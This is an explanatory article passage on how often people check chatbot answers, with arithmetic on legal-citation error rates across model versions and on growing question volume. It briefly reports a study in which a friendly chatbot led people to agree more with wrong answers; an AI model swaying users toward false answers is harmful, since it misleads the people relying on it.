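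A friendly chatbot also led people to agree more with wrong answers. Consulting other AI systems was associated with higher accuracy, but searching the web was not. This result may make a second chatbot look like a better check than it usually is, because Yazan and colleagues chose the wrong answers themselves, and another AI had no particular reason to repeat them.

If checking a chatbot's answers is mostly a personal habit, a publicised failure could greatly change the behaviour of a few people without affecting others. Suppose 30% of users always check and 70% never do, and a failure leads one in ten of those who never check to start always checking. The share of users who check would rise to 37%. A yearly survey might detect that rise, but wouldn't show whether the failure caused it.

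### How much checking do the answers need?

As with the bookkeeper's invoices, people can be right to become less careful if a system has improved. Liu and colleagues measured different error rates for legal citations across versions of ChatGPT, so how far people can safely relax depends on the version. Error rates for everyday questions may be quite different.

If checking a citation always reveals any error, a lawyer who checked 90% of GPT-3.5's citations, about a quarter of which were wrong, would have let through errors in about 2.5% of citations. With the best GPT-4o, the lawyer could have checked nothing and let through only 1.23%. The later GPT-5.1 got 6.57% wrong, so the lawyer would have had to check about 62% of its citations to keep the figure at 2.5%. A lawyer moving from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 could therefore have cut checking from 90% to 62% without letting through more errors,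 but stopping entirely would have let through more than twice as many.

People can get more wrong answers from a chatbot even as it becomes more accurate, if they also ask more questions. Someone who asked one question a day when 10% of answers were wrong got about three wrong answers a month. If they now ask ten a day and 2% are wrong, they get about six, so they have twice as many chances to be misled even though they have reason to be less suspicious of each answer.
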